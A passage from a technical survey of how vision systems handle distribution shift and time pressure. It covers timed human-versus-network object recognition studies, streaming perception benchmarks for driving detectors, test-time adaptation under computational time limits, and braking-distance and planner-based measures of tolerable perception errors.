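The evidence that UAT works under shift therefore comes from tests. Besides the noisy photographs, Bajpai and Hanawal tested UAT on captioning objects that rarely or never appear in the usual training captions. On CIDEr, another measure of agreement with human captions, UAT scored 1.2 points below the full network on familiar objects and 2.1 points below on unfamiliar ones. The full network scored slightly higher on unfamiliar objects (124.8) than on familiar ones (123.7), so this was a mild test of robustness.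 UAT's other tests covered language and questions about images, and none involved finding objects in a road scene.

UAT could also be slow to react to a sudden change, because it weights all past inputs equally when it averages rewards. If a threshold's average covers 30,000 clear frames, fog will make up half of it only after 30,000 foggy frames, which take 50 minutes at ten frames a second. Forgetting old rewards would shorten this delay but make the averages less reliable.

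## Timed comparisons of people and networks

People recognize some objects, such as a parked car, at a glance but may need a longer look at others, such as a bicycle lying on its side. Several research groups have tested people and networks on the same images to find out whether, in unfamiliar conditions, extra time helps people and extra computation helps networks.

### How to time a person

When people can answer at any time, they take longer on hard images, so a plot of accuracy against response time mixes the effect of time with the effect of difficulty. To avoid this, an experimenter can sound a beep at a set delay after the image appears and count only answers given close to the beep. Repeating the test with other delays gives a speed-accuracy curve.

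An experimenter can also limit viewing time. The image appears for a fraction of a second, and then a mask, a meaningless pattern, replaces it and interrupts the brain's processing. The person can then take as long as necessary to answer. A response deadline, by contrast, includes the time needed to choose an answer and move the hand, so a 150 ms deadline is very different from 150 ms of viewing.

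*SATBench* (Subramanian, Price et al., 2022) used the beep method with ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, such as dog, truck and oven. The beep came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the image appeared, with a separate block of 210 trials for each delay. Participants answered by clicking one of 16 buttons, and the image stayed on the screen until they did. If they didn't answer in time, the researchers substituted a random category.

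The study recruited 193 people online and excluded 45 who missed the beep by more than 100 ms in over half of their trials. Of the remaining 148, 58 saw colour and greyscale images, 45 saw greyscale images with different amounts of noise, and 45 saw colour images with different amounts of blur. The 500 ms deadline was too short for most people to recognize the image and click, so it serves as a worst case.

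### Steps in place of milliseconds

The researchers gave the same images to four kinds of network that can answer after different amounts of computation. ConvRNN feeds its layers' outputs back into them, so the researchers measured its time in cycles. MSDNet and SCAN have early exits. CNet lets later blocks start on partial results from earlier ones and gives an answer at each step. The researchers also tested a serial version of CNet without this overlap.

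Each network gave five answers per image, which the researchers paired in order with the five response times. This pairing is an assumption, and a person's response time includes delays unrelated to recognition, such as about 70 ms in the retina and several hundred milliseconds to plan and make the movement. Subramanian and colleagues allow for such delays by assuming a linear relationship with a free intercept. But the beeps are unevenly spaced, with 400 ms between the first two and 200 ms between the others.

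The peer-reviewed version, *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (2025), supports its choice of steps by correlating step number with the number of arithmetic operations. The correlation was 0.96 for both versions of CNet, 0.94 for ConvRNN, 0.72 for MSDNet and 0.70 for SCAN. The paper calls the relationship nearly linear, but the values for MSDNet and SCAN are weak support for this. If a network used the same total computation at steps one to four and more only at step five, the correlation would still be 0.71, which is the lowest possible value for five totals that never decrease.

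Even a perfect correlation would show only that the steps are equal in computation, not how many milliseconds of human vision each step represents. The curves can therefore be compared in shape, but they cannot show whether a network is faster than a person.

### How the curves differed

People became more accurate with more time in every condition, and their accuracy ranged from chance (6.25%) to 75%. MSDNet's accuracy hardly changed after its first exit, and SCAN's rose slowly over a small range. The two versions of CNet came closest to the human curves.

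Subramanian and colleagues compared the curves in three ways. The curve-fit error is the root-mean-square difference between a network's accuracy and a person's over the five times, averaged over the image conditions. The category-wise correlation compares how accuracy changes for each of the 16 categories, and only the CNets exceeded 0.5. The third measure, steepness, is the average curvature of a smooth curve fitted to the accuracies:

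w(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is time, λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. People's steepness stayed almost the same at every level of noise and blur. The networks' steepness varied between 2-fold and 100-fold. Noise made people less accurate, but it did not make them fail more abruptly when time was short. For most of the networks, a curve measured on clean images would be a poor guide to the cost of hurrying on degraded ones. (Curvature depends on the scale of the time axis, so differences between people and networks are less reliable than changes within one network.)

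The networks were also more sensitive than people to degraded images. The CNets matched people on clean images, but on noisy or blurred images their best accuracy fell to as little as 20% of people's untimed accuracy. People's best timed accuracy never fell below 40%. The networks had trained on clean images, so noise and blur were a distribution shift for them.

CNet resembled people at least partly because its training allows more error in early answers. The other networks' training did not encourage gradual improvement in this way. ConvRNN did worst overall, although researchers often favour recurrent networks as models of human vision. RTNet, another network, accumulates evidence over repeated runs with randomly varied weights and stops when the evidence reaches a threshold, much like Wald's sequential test. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev found in 2024 that RTNet predicted people's accuracy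 and response times on handwritten digits better than CNet did.

### Objects in unusual poses

Rotating an object changes its whole image, while noise and blur leave its outline roughly in place. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) rendered three-dimensional models of 51 kinds of object without a background. EfficientNet, a classifier that had done well on rotated objects, labelled 180 random rotations of each. The researchers then selected 51 upright views, 51 rotated views that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 45 it had labelled wrongly.

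Each viewer chose between the correct label and a wrong label based on EfficientNet's guesses. Twelve people saw each image for 40 ms and another twelve saw it for 150 ms, and a mask followed each image. Everyone later judged the same images without a time limit and took 2.0 seconds on average. The table compares their accuracy with that of five image classifiers and seven vision-language models.

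| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
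| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 70% corresponds to recognizing about 40% of the objects and guessing the rest. At 150 ms, people had already reached their best accuracy on upright objects but were ten points short of it on rotated ones. Further viewing therefore helped only with unusual poses, which is good evidence that people use extra time to cope with unfamiliar views.

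The image selection exaggerates the classifiers' weakness. EfficientNet failed on nearly half of the rotated images in the test but on only 14.5% of random poses in earlier work. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the others. Reweighting these two scores to match the 14.5% failure rate gives an average of about 76%, still far below people's accuracy.

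People given only 40 ms were about as accurate as the classifiers, but they made different errors. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two viewers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of images. Agreement on 79% would give a κ of 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, while most people recognized it. People often confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, though every classifier got it right. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details, but they did not vary the two separately.

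The classifiers differed in architecture and training but tended to fail on the same poses. A second classifier would therefore be a poor backup for the first, as Gottschalk and colleagues found with small networks.

The Gemini models were an important exception, nearly matching people who had no time limit. They may have used the two labels to reinterpret the image, as people can, or their training data may have included more rotated objects, possibly even the test objects, whose three-dimensional models were available online. Ollikka and colleagues did not measure how much computation any model used, so their results do not show that extra computation explains Gemini's success.

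### Grading images by viewing time

Viewing time can also measure how hard an image is. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people 4,771 images of household objects for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds. A mask followed each image, and people then picked one of 50 labels. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest time at which more than half of them chose correctly. Seven people saw each image at each duration, so the estimate for a single image is rough, but the whole set contains more than 200,000 judgements.

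Half of the images came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took at home to show objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Both sets were weighted heavily towards easy images, which account for nearly 90% of measured performance. Hard images were often poorly lit or showed objects that were partly hidden or unusual examples of their kind. In a laboratory check with 12 people, accuracy was nearly perfect after 10 seconds, even on the hardest images.

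A test set of mostly easy images can hide how much accuracy is lost by using a smaller network. The table gives the accuracy of several networks on images that most people recognized in 17 ms (easy) and on images that needed more than 250 ms (hard). All the networks except CLIP had extra training on ImageNet photographs of the 50 objects, so ObjectNet is the shifted test.

| Network | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | ObjectNet, easy | ObjectNet, hard |
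|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 49.0% | 76.1% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50, more training data | 96.2% | 77.9% | 94.0% | 47.2% |
| MSDNet, first exit | 78.8% | 33.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% |
| MSDNet, third exit | 91.9% | 51.4% | 70.9% | 22.3% |
| MSDNet, fifth exit | 94.4% | 52.2% | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.1% | 72.3% | 97.4% | 70.1% |

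ResNet-152 has far more layers than ResNet-18. The two are equally good on easy ImageNet images, but ResNet-152 leads by 24 points on hard ones. On hard ObjectNet images, it leads by only 10 points and still gets more than two thirds wrong.

### Does more computation help in the same way?

The MSDNet rows show the closest equivalent to giving a network more time. Continuing from the first exit to the third doubled accuracy on hard ObjectNet images, but continuing through the last two exits did not increase it further. People given 10 seconds recognized nearly all of these images. Training ResNet-50 on a much larger image collection raised its accuracy on these images by 20 points without making the network larger.

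Other networks do gain from extra computation under shift. Kubaty and colleagues' early-exit network gained more on clip art than on photographs when its budget rose from half to three quarters of the full computation. So the benefit depends on what a network's later layers have learned to do.

People also use extra viewing time for different kinds of processing. Ollikka and colleagues list several processes that could explain the benefit. The brain may collect more evidence from a noisy signal, or later visual areas may send information back to earlier ones, which seems to begin after about 80 ms. With still more time, people can move their eyes to inspect different parts of an object. The classifiers in the study process the image once, from first layer to last, so running them on a slower processor would take longer without changing their answers.

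The same images tend to be hard for networks and people. Mayo and colleagues found that images with longer minimum viewing times reached a stable label in later layers of a ResNet-50. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for VGGT, a 24-layer network, in an odd-one-out task. Each additional layer VGGT needed to settle on the right answer corresponded to about 31 ms of human response time. The correlation was 0.80 for averages over groups of trials, but only 0.16 once the analysis controlled for VGGT's confidence. The measure requires VGGT to reach the right answer, so it does not show whether more layers would correct VGGT's mistakes.

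### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for models from 2025 or 2026 on the images from the unusual-poses study. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026) tested somewhat older models on 600 ObjectNet images in ten categories. The 25 participants scored 86% after 50 ms and 92% after 200 ms. CoCa, a model trained on images and text, matched their accuracy at 200 ms and was numerically ahead at 50 ms. The older convolutional networks did worse than people at both durations.

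Kul and Wills warn that people's performance at 200 ms is not the upper limit of what they can do. They found that people's accuracy held up when they had to name objects freely, while the models' accuracy declined without further training. Whether a model has reached human accuracy therefore depends on how long the people could look and whether they had a list of answers to choose from.

Current vision-language models have trouble with rotation. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open-source models detected whether an object had rotated with 84.2% accuracy on average. On two tests of how far it had rotated, they scored 37.1% and 39.2%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), nine people judged without error whether one written character was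 a rotated copy of another, taking 2.3 to 2.9 seconds on average, while current models made mistakes. But a model could recognize an upside-down chair without being able to judge its angle, so these results neither confirm nor overturn Gemini's success with unusual poses.

Some newer models can also use more computation on a hard image by generating intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) uses the number of tokens as a substitute for response time in searches for a target among letters and bars. The leading models' token counts and accuracy broadly resembled people's response times and accuracy, with differences in counting and in deciding that a target was absent. The tests had only 25 trials per condition and used no natural scenes. An experiment closer to the human ones would test one model on the same rotated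 objects with low and high token limits and compare its accuracy.

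## Benchmarks that count processing time

In the tests described so far, the image stayed the same while a person or network processed it, but a road scene keeps changing. If a detector takes 700 ms to process a frame, it can locate a cyclist perfectly in that frame, but the cyclist may have ridden out of the predicted box by the time the planner receives it.

Listing accuracy and latency side by side does not show this loss, because the effect of a delay depends on how fast things move across the image. A 200 ms delay has almost no effect while a car waits in a queue but a large one while it turns. Many benchmarks do not even list both numbers. *SPARK* (2026), which describes a perception system for racing cars, notes that tests on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, ignore latency and that researchers rarely time their algorithms on identical hardware.

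### Scoring an output against the present

Streaming accuracy combines the two numbers by letting the world move on during the computation. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, introduced it. The benchmark plays a recorded video at its original speed. The system takes the newest frame whenever it is free and publishes an output whenever one is ready. Each time a frame arrives, the benchmark picks the latest finished output and compares it with the true labels of the new frame. If output j finished at time s_j, the output that counts at time t is

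φ(t) = the largest j for which s_j < t

The benchmark then pairs the ground truth at every frame with the output φ selects and applies any ordinary accuracy measure to the pairs. If the system hasn't finished a new output, the benchmark scores the previous one again. Each frame is scored the moment it arrives, before any system can process it, so every system has to predict from earlier frames, even if it only assumes that nothing has moved.

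A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33.3 ms, starting with frame 0. A detector that takes 30 ms per frame finishes each one before the next arrives, so it skips none, and its outputs are always one frame old. A detector that takes 100 ms finishes frame 0 exactly as frame 3 arrives, which is too late to count for frame 3. It then starts on frame 3, having skipped frames 1 and 2, and continues to skip two out of every three frames.

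| Frame arriving | Output of the 30 ms detector | Output of the 100 ms detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | from frame 3, 33 ms old | from frame 0, 133 ms old |
| 5 | from frame 4, 33 ms old | from frame 0, 167 ms old |
| 6 | from frame 5, 33 ms old | from frame 0, 200 ms old |
| 7 | from frame 6, 33 ms old | from frame 3, 133 ms old |
| 8 | from frame 7, 33 ms old | from frame 3, 167 ms old |
| 9 | from frame 8, 33 ms old | from frame 3, 200 ms old |

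The slow detector's outputs are 167 ms old on average, well over its 100 ms running time. Suppose both detectors draw perfect boxes around a car that is 60 pixels wide and moves sideways by 5 pixels per frame. One frame later, the box and the car share 55 of the 65 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.846. After six frames, the overlap is 0.33. Average precision is a mean over ten minimum overlaps for a correct box, from 0.5 to 0.95. The fast detector's box meets seven of these thresholds. The slow detector's box just meets the lowest one in one frame out of three and meets none in the other two.

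A detector can sometimes produce fresher outputs by waiting for the next frame. If the slow detector took 99 ms, it would finish frame 0 just before frame 3 arrived. It could start at once on frame 2, which is already 32 ms old, or wait 1 ms for frame 3. If it never waits, its outputs will soon be 167 ms old on average again, whereas waiting for the fresh frame each time lowers the average to 133 ms. Li and colleagues' simple rule is to wait if the newest frame available at the end of the next run would be fresher than the newest one available now.

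### From 38.0 to 6.2

To apply the measure, Li and colleagues created the dataset Argoverse-HD by labelling eight kinds of object, such as people, cars and stop signs, in every frame of driving videos from two American cities. The videos run at 30 frames a second. The validation set has 24 of them, each 15 to 30 seconds long, for about 15,000 frames in all. The researchers ran existing detectors on one graphics processor without retraining them.

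| System | Running time per frame | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HTC, time not counted | 701 ms | 38.0 |
| HTC, streamed | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth resolution | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, half resolution | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, with the waiting rule | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with tracking and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, three-quarter resolution, with all of these | 93 ms | 17.8 |

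HTC, an accurate but slow detector, lost more than four fifths of its score. RetinaNet, which kept up with the camera, scored no higher overall. It beat HTC on large objects (18.1 against 9.3) but scored zero on small ones, because shrinking its images had blurred them away. Engineers often require a detector to finish before the next frame arrives. On these videos, with the detectors of 2020, that requirement would have ruled out the best single detector, which took longer than one frame interval to run.

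Some of the gain came from changes outside the network. Moving image resizing from the main processor to the graphics processor saved 21 ms, which raised Mask R-CNN's score from 10.6 to 12.0.

Forecasting produced the largest gain. The system matches boxes in successive outputs by their overlap to estimate each object's speed, and a Kalman filter then predicts each box's position in the coming frame. Together, these steps take less than 2 ms. Once forecasting made up for some of the delay, a slower detector with sharper images became the best choice. The best trade-off between speed and accuracy therefore depends on how the rest of the system handles delay. In simulation, unlimited processors raised the score only to 20.3, because each frame still took as long to process.

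### Detectors that predict the next frame

By 2022 several good detectors could process a frame within the 33 ms between frames. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, point out that the benchmark scores any such detector against the next frame, whether it takes 5 ms or 32 ms. More speed no longer improves the score, so a designer should use the most accurate model that fits into the interval and train it to predict one frame ahead.

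Their detector, StreamYOLO, trains on sets of three frames. It receives the previous and current frames and learns to predict the boxes in the next one. Training gives more weight to fast-moving objects. In use, the detector keeps the previous frame's features in memory, so it processes only one new image at a time and adds less than 1 ms to the running time. The table gives average precision on Argoverse-HD for three sizes of the underlying detector, YOLOX.

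| Size | Time not counted | Streamed | Streamed, trained to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.0 | 26.3 | 28.8 |
| Medium | 34.5 | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Large | 38.3 | 31.2 | 36.1 |

Training the large model to predict recovered about two thirds of the accuracy it had lost to delay. An untrained Kalman filter behind the same detector also achieved most of that gain, reaching 35.5. The learned prediction had a clearer advantage when Yang and colleagues dropped every other frame to simulate double speed. In that test, the plain detector scored 24.9, the filter 31.8 and StreamYOLO 33.3.

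Differences in speed below 33 ms do not affect the score because the benchmark evaluates outputs only when a frame arrives. A planner that reads outputs continuously would still benefit from the 5 ms detector's speed. With a camera running at 60 frames per second, the interval between frames would shrink to 16.7 ms, and the large model, which takes about 18 ms, would start to miss frames.

Prediction also makes a detector vulnerable to distribution shift in a new way. On static footage, a basic version of StreamYOLO scored 36.4 where the plain detector scored 38.3, apparently because it moved boxes that should have stayed in place. Adding a separate path for the current frame's features fixed this. A longer version of the paper, *StreamYOLO* (2022), reports that a detector trained at a single driving speed can't predict well at others, so a change in the car's own speed can be a distribution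 shift. The detector is therefore trained on a mixture of speeds.

### When the delay varies

StreamYOLO predicts exactly one frame ahead, which is right only while every frame takes less than 33 ms to process. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *DaDe*, slowed StreamYOLO down by running up to three models on one graphics processor. Their detector, DaDe, estimates the current delay D from the latest preprocessing and inference times. It then predicts ⌊D/T⌋ + 1 frames ahead, where T is the time between frames and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To do so, it compares the current frame with the one from the same number of frames ago.

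| Average delay | YOLOX (no prediction) | StreamYOLO | DaDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 31.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 39 ms | 23.0 | 29.1 | 29.8 |
| 63 ms | 19.2 | 25.7 | 27.2 |

StreamYOLO's score fell by 7.6 points with the first 15 ms of extra delay and by another 3.4 with the next 24 ms. Most of the loss came from the total delay exceeding the frame interval. DaDe, which accounts for the delay, recovered only a small part of that loss, so avoiding the delay was much more useful than accounting for it.

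A hot day could cause this kind of delay. Jo and colleagues found that their hardware slowed to 70% of its speed at 90°C and to as little as half at 100°C. At 70% speed, a 24 ms detector takes 34 ms and no longer finishes within the interval, even though the network and images haven't changed.

Busy scenes also slow perception. *ADPerf* (2025) measured the latency of the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware and found that it rose with the number of objects detected. *All You Need for Object Detection* adds that weather artifacts can change the number of lidar points a network processes, and so the time per frame. Heavy snow could therefore make a detector both slower and less accurate. The simulated version of the streaming benchmark, in which the researcher assigns each module a running time, captures this slowdown only if the assigned times depend on the scene.

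A streaming score depends on the hardware as well as the detector, because the same detector can finish within the interval on one processor and miss it on another. Li and colleagues accept this as appropriate for machines that act in the world. On their own hardware, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of at most half a point.

### A different model for each scene

A car that always uses the same model needs one that works both at a red light and during a turn. In *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments*, Sela, Gog and colleagues (2022) tested whether switching between models would work better. They scored tracking with a measure that subtracts points for missed objects, false positives and confused identities. On recordings from Waymo's cars, their largest detector's score fell from 38.9 to 16.2 when they counted processing time. A mid-sized detector's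 score fell less, from 32.1 to 26.7.

The best model changed from one second to the next. Slow, accurate models did best in difficult scenes with little movement, such as a stop at a junction with sun glare or drops on the lens, while fast models did best in simple scenes with rapid movement. This matters for distribution shift because small networks tend to lose the most accuracy in glare or with a wet lens. A stationary car has time to run a larger network, but a car that meets the same glare at speed needs both accuracy and low latency, and possibly none of the candidate models provides both.

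The Octopus system picks one of 18 settings every second. Each setting combines one of six detectors with one of three limits on how long the tracker keeps an object that is no longer detected. A random forest, a collection of decision trees, predicts the score of each setting from features of the previous second, such as how fast the bounding boxes move and how many there are. The prediction takes at most 6 ms.

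| Choice of setting | Waymo | Argoverse |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed setting, the best on average | 25.1 | 49.4 |
| Octopus | 27.0 | 51.1 |
| Whichever setting was best one second earlier | 27.2 | 51.9 |
| Best setting for every second, known in advance | 31.2 | 57.9 |

Octopus captured a third of the possible gain on Waymo's data and a fifth on Argoverse. Even perfect knowledge of the previous second would have done only slightly better, so much of the remaining gain is probably out of reach for any method that looks only at the past. Octopus also responds mainly to movement. Box speed and the overlap between successive boxes made up over half of the weight in its predictions, and the time of day, its only direct hint of darkness or low sun, made up less than 1%. Keeping all six detectors ready took 13.9 GB of memory. (In describing the earlier work, Sela and colleagues credit the rise to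 17.8 to the choice of model alone. The best model by itself reached only 12.0, and the rest came from the waiting rule and forecasting, with sharper images once forecasting was in place.)

More recent work extends the streaming idea to other sensors and tasks. *Perceive What Matters* (2026) runs a person detector and a pose estimator only on frames that seem to need them, which cut latency by up to 27.5%. *Bend the Clock* (2026) uses event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames, to predict detections for the moment they become available. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) applies the latest-output rule to tracking in very large drone images, where processing one frame takes seconds.

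### Test-time adaptation on a moving stream

Test-time adaptation takes time, but researchers usually hold back new data until the network has finished each adjustment. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024) instead supplied data at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which the unadapted network can process it.

Under their rule, a method that is C times slower than the stream, with C rounded up to a whole number, adapts on every Cth batch of images. The most recently adapted network labels the batches in between. A method that runs at half the stream's speed therefore adapts on only every other batch, but the system still labels all of them.

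Alfarra and colleagues tested 15 methods from 2017 to 2023, mostly with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table lists average error rates for some of them.

| Method | Data wait | Data keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| AdaBN | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| BN | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| TENT | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
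| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |

AdaBN and BN lose no accuracy, because they only recompute the averages the network uses to normalize its features, during the ordinary pass. TENT changes weights to make the network's predictions more confident and is three times slower than the stream. DDA cleans each image with a generative model and is 810 times slower, so it rarely adapts and ends up with the accuracy of the unadapted network. SAR, from 2023, fell from second place to fourth, behind SHOT, from 2020. (The paper's text puts BN ahead of SAR under time pressure, but its table puts SAR ahead.) EATA stayed first because it rejects unhelpful images quickly, before the slow step.

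SAR regained second place when the data arrived at an eighth of the original speed. Skipping batches also helped TENT and SHOT when the researchers ran all the corruptions in sequence without resetting the network, because adapting less often kept them from fitting the early corruptions too closely. But the error rate of RoTTA, a method for streams that change over time, rose from 26.5% to 49.0% on CIFAR-10-C when the data kept arriving while it adapted, compared with 43.5% for the network without adaptation.

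The protocol is lenient in letting a second copy of the network label the skipped batches without adding processing time, which a small onboard computer may be unable to do. It is harsh on methods that are only slightly too slow, because the rounding makes a method that is 1.1 times slower than the stream lose as many batches as one that is twice as slow.

### Three prices for time

In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) removed both features and measured time in milliseconds instead of multiples of the network's own speed. They also argue that the consequences of lateness depend on the use, and give three measures.

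With hard deadlines, batches arrive at a fixed interval and any that the system cannot take are lost:

discrete utility = share of batches served × accuracy on those batches

Where a late answer is still worth something, each answer loses value with its delay. If d is the added delay, λ the network's ordinary running time and T the response time at which an answer is worth half, then

value of an answer = accuracy / (1 + d/(T − λ))

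The amortised measure covers devices with limited total computation, such as a battery-powered drone. The method adapts the network until its extra time reaches a budget, and the network then stays fixed. The score is the average accuracy over both phases.

Sreeram and colleagues ran nine methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C under 16 time limits. The table shows averages at the strictest setting of each measure, for a ResNet-50 that takes about 39 ms to process a batch of 64 images.

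| Method | Time per batch | No time limit | A batch every 39.9 ms | Value halves at 50 ms | 1 s of extra time in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 ms | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |

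Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions. Across the 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, it came first in 29 and did worse than no adaptation in 79. ETA, a close relative of EATA, never came first without a time limit but did so in 103 of the 240 combinations.

Under the discrete measure, a method that serves a share α of the batches beats the unadapted network only if it is more than 1/α times as accurate on those batches. ETA serves 41% of batches at the fastest setting, so it needs more than 44.4% accuracy, and it reaches 45.6%. To match AdaBN, ETA would need 75%, and SAR, which serves a fifth of the batches, would need almost 150%. If ETA's accuracy on served batches stayed at 45.6%, it would overtake AdaBN once it could serve about 70% of all batches, which would happen with batches arriving about every 68 ms. With 160 ms between batches,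 the ranking was nearly the same as without a time limit.

The near-zero scores in the last column have a different cause. The budget ran out after a small fraction of the images, and most of the methods that change weights then froze the network half-adapted, where it did no better than guessing. SHOT-IM avoided this because it keeps the averages from the original training. This is the most worrying failure for a vehicle, because an interruption would leave perception worse than no adaptation would.

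The results come from a single random seed, and the best method changed with the network and the processor. The batch size also limits how well the results apply to driving. One camera at 30 frames a second takes more than two seconds to fill a batch of 64, and waiting for it would add far more delay than any of the methods. The timings suit a computer that serves dozens of cameras, which is the example Sreeram and colleagues use.

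### Bad weather, broken sensors and recorded roads

Few benchmarks count processing time on moving scenes under severe shift. The tests of test-time adaptation count time and apply severe shift, but they use shuffled photographs, and the streaming benchmarks use moving scenes mostly in familiar conditions. *DyRoNet* (2024) comes closest, reporting streaming scores for several detectors by weather and by day or night. Scores were generally better by day. But the small StreamYOLO scored 16.2 on one clip and 48.3 on another in the same weather, so differences between scenes can easily outweigh the effect of weather unless the test applies several kinds of weather to the same drive.

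*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) uses versions of nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving, with simulated fog, snow, rain, glare and night, and others in which the lidar or a camera fails. Counting processing time in these tests would be a modest extension, and it would directly measure whether a faster detector loses more accuracy in fog than a slower one.

In the timings by Karimov and colleagues, every size of YOLO12 finished within 33 ms at 16-bit precision. On that card, a streaming benchmark at 30 frames per second would not penalize the largest model for its size. The largest model was also far more accurate in noise than the smallest, so choosing the smallest would sacrifice robustness for speed that doesn't improve the benchmark score. On a slower onboard computer, or with several networks sharing one chip, the largest model could miss the 33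 ms interval, and either model could then score higher.

Streaming scores also weight all errors of the same type equally. Missing a pedestrian in the car's path lowers average precision no more than missing one on the far pavement. Misses in consecutive frames, which can make a tracker lose an object, lower the score about as much as scattered ones. Much of the evidence also comes from the same 24 videos, which researchers were still using to compare later detectors such as *DAMO-StreamNet* (2023).

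The videos are recordings, so the detector's output can't change them. If the detector loses the car ahead for a second, the next frame still shows the view of a driver who saw that car and braked. A late or missing box therefore lowers the score only for the frames it affects.

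## Closed-loop tests of perception errors in driving and robotics

In a closed-loop test, a car or robot acts on faulty perception, and its actions change what its sensors receive next. Two detectors with equal scores can lead the car to drive very differently. If one detector misses a parked car 80 m behind the vehicle and the other misses a stopped car 30 m ahead, each has made one false negative, but only the second miss can cause a crash.

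Safety standards have done little to help distinguish such errors. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for manufacturers to provide at least the rates of false negatives and false positives and lets them choose any other measures, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021). Researchers have therefore proposed their own definitions of a tolerable error.

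### Braking distance as a limit

The simplest definition uses the distance a car needs to stop. At speed v and constant braking a, that distance is

d = v² / (2a)

An error is tolerable if it ends while the car can still brake hard enough to stop before the obstacle. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers a car with a top speed of 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). From that speed, it needs 30.7 m to stop comfortably, braking at 2.01 m/s², and 21.6 m to stop in an emergency, braking at 2.86 m/s². To stop comfortably 4 m from a stopped vehicle, it should start braking 34.7 m away, but it can start up to 1.2 seconds late and still avoid a crash by braking at the emergency rate.

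Latency and bad weather both reduce the distance left for braking, so together they can cause a crash that neither would cause alone. In clear weather, if perception reports the vehicle 0.4 seconds late, the car starts braking at 30.3 m and stops in time. If fog hides the vehicle until it is 25 m away, emergency braking without the delay stops the car 3.4 m short. With both the fog and the delay, the car hits the vehicle at about 2.4 m/s.

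Huang and colleagues found a similar threshold on the road. Their car completed every trip with one extra second of delay but none with two extra seconds.

### How much an error changes the plan

Braking distance says nothing about an obstacle beside the lane or a choice between two routes. A more general method runs the planner twice, on the true objects and on the detected ones, and compares the results. In 2020 Philion and colleagues proposed the planner KL-divergence (PKL) for planners that assign probabilities to the car's future positions. Let p(x) be the probability of position x given the true objects, and q(x) its probability given the detected ones. The divergence at one future moment is

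Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

and PKL adds up these values over the next few seconds. Suppose the planner gives driving on a 90% chance and braking 10% when it receives the true objects, but 50% each when it receives the detected ones. Treating these two choices as the only positions, the divergence is 0.37. A missed car behind the vehicle would hardly change the probabilities, so its divergence would be close to zero.

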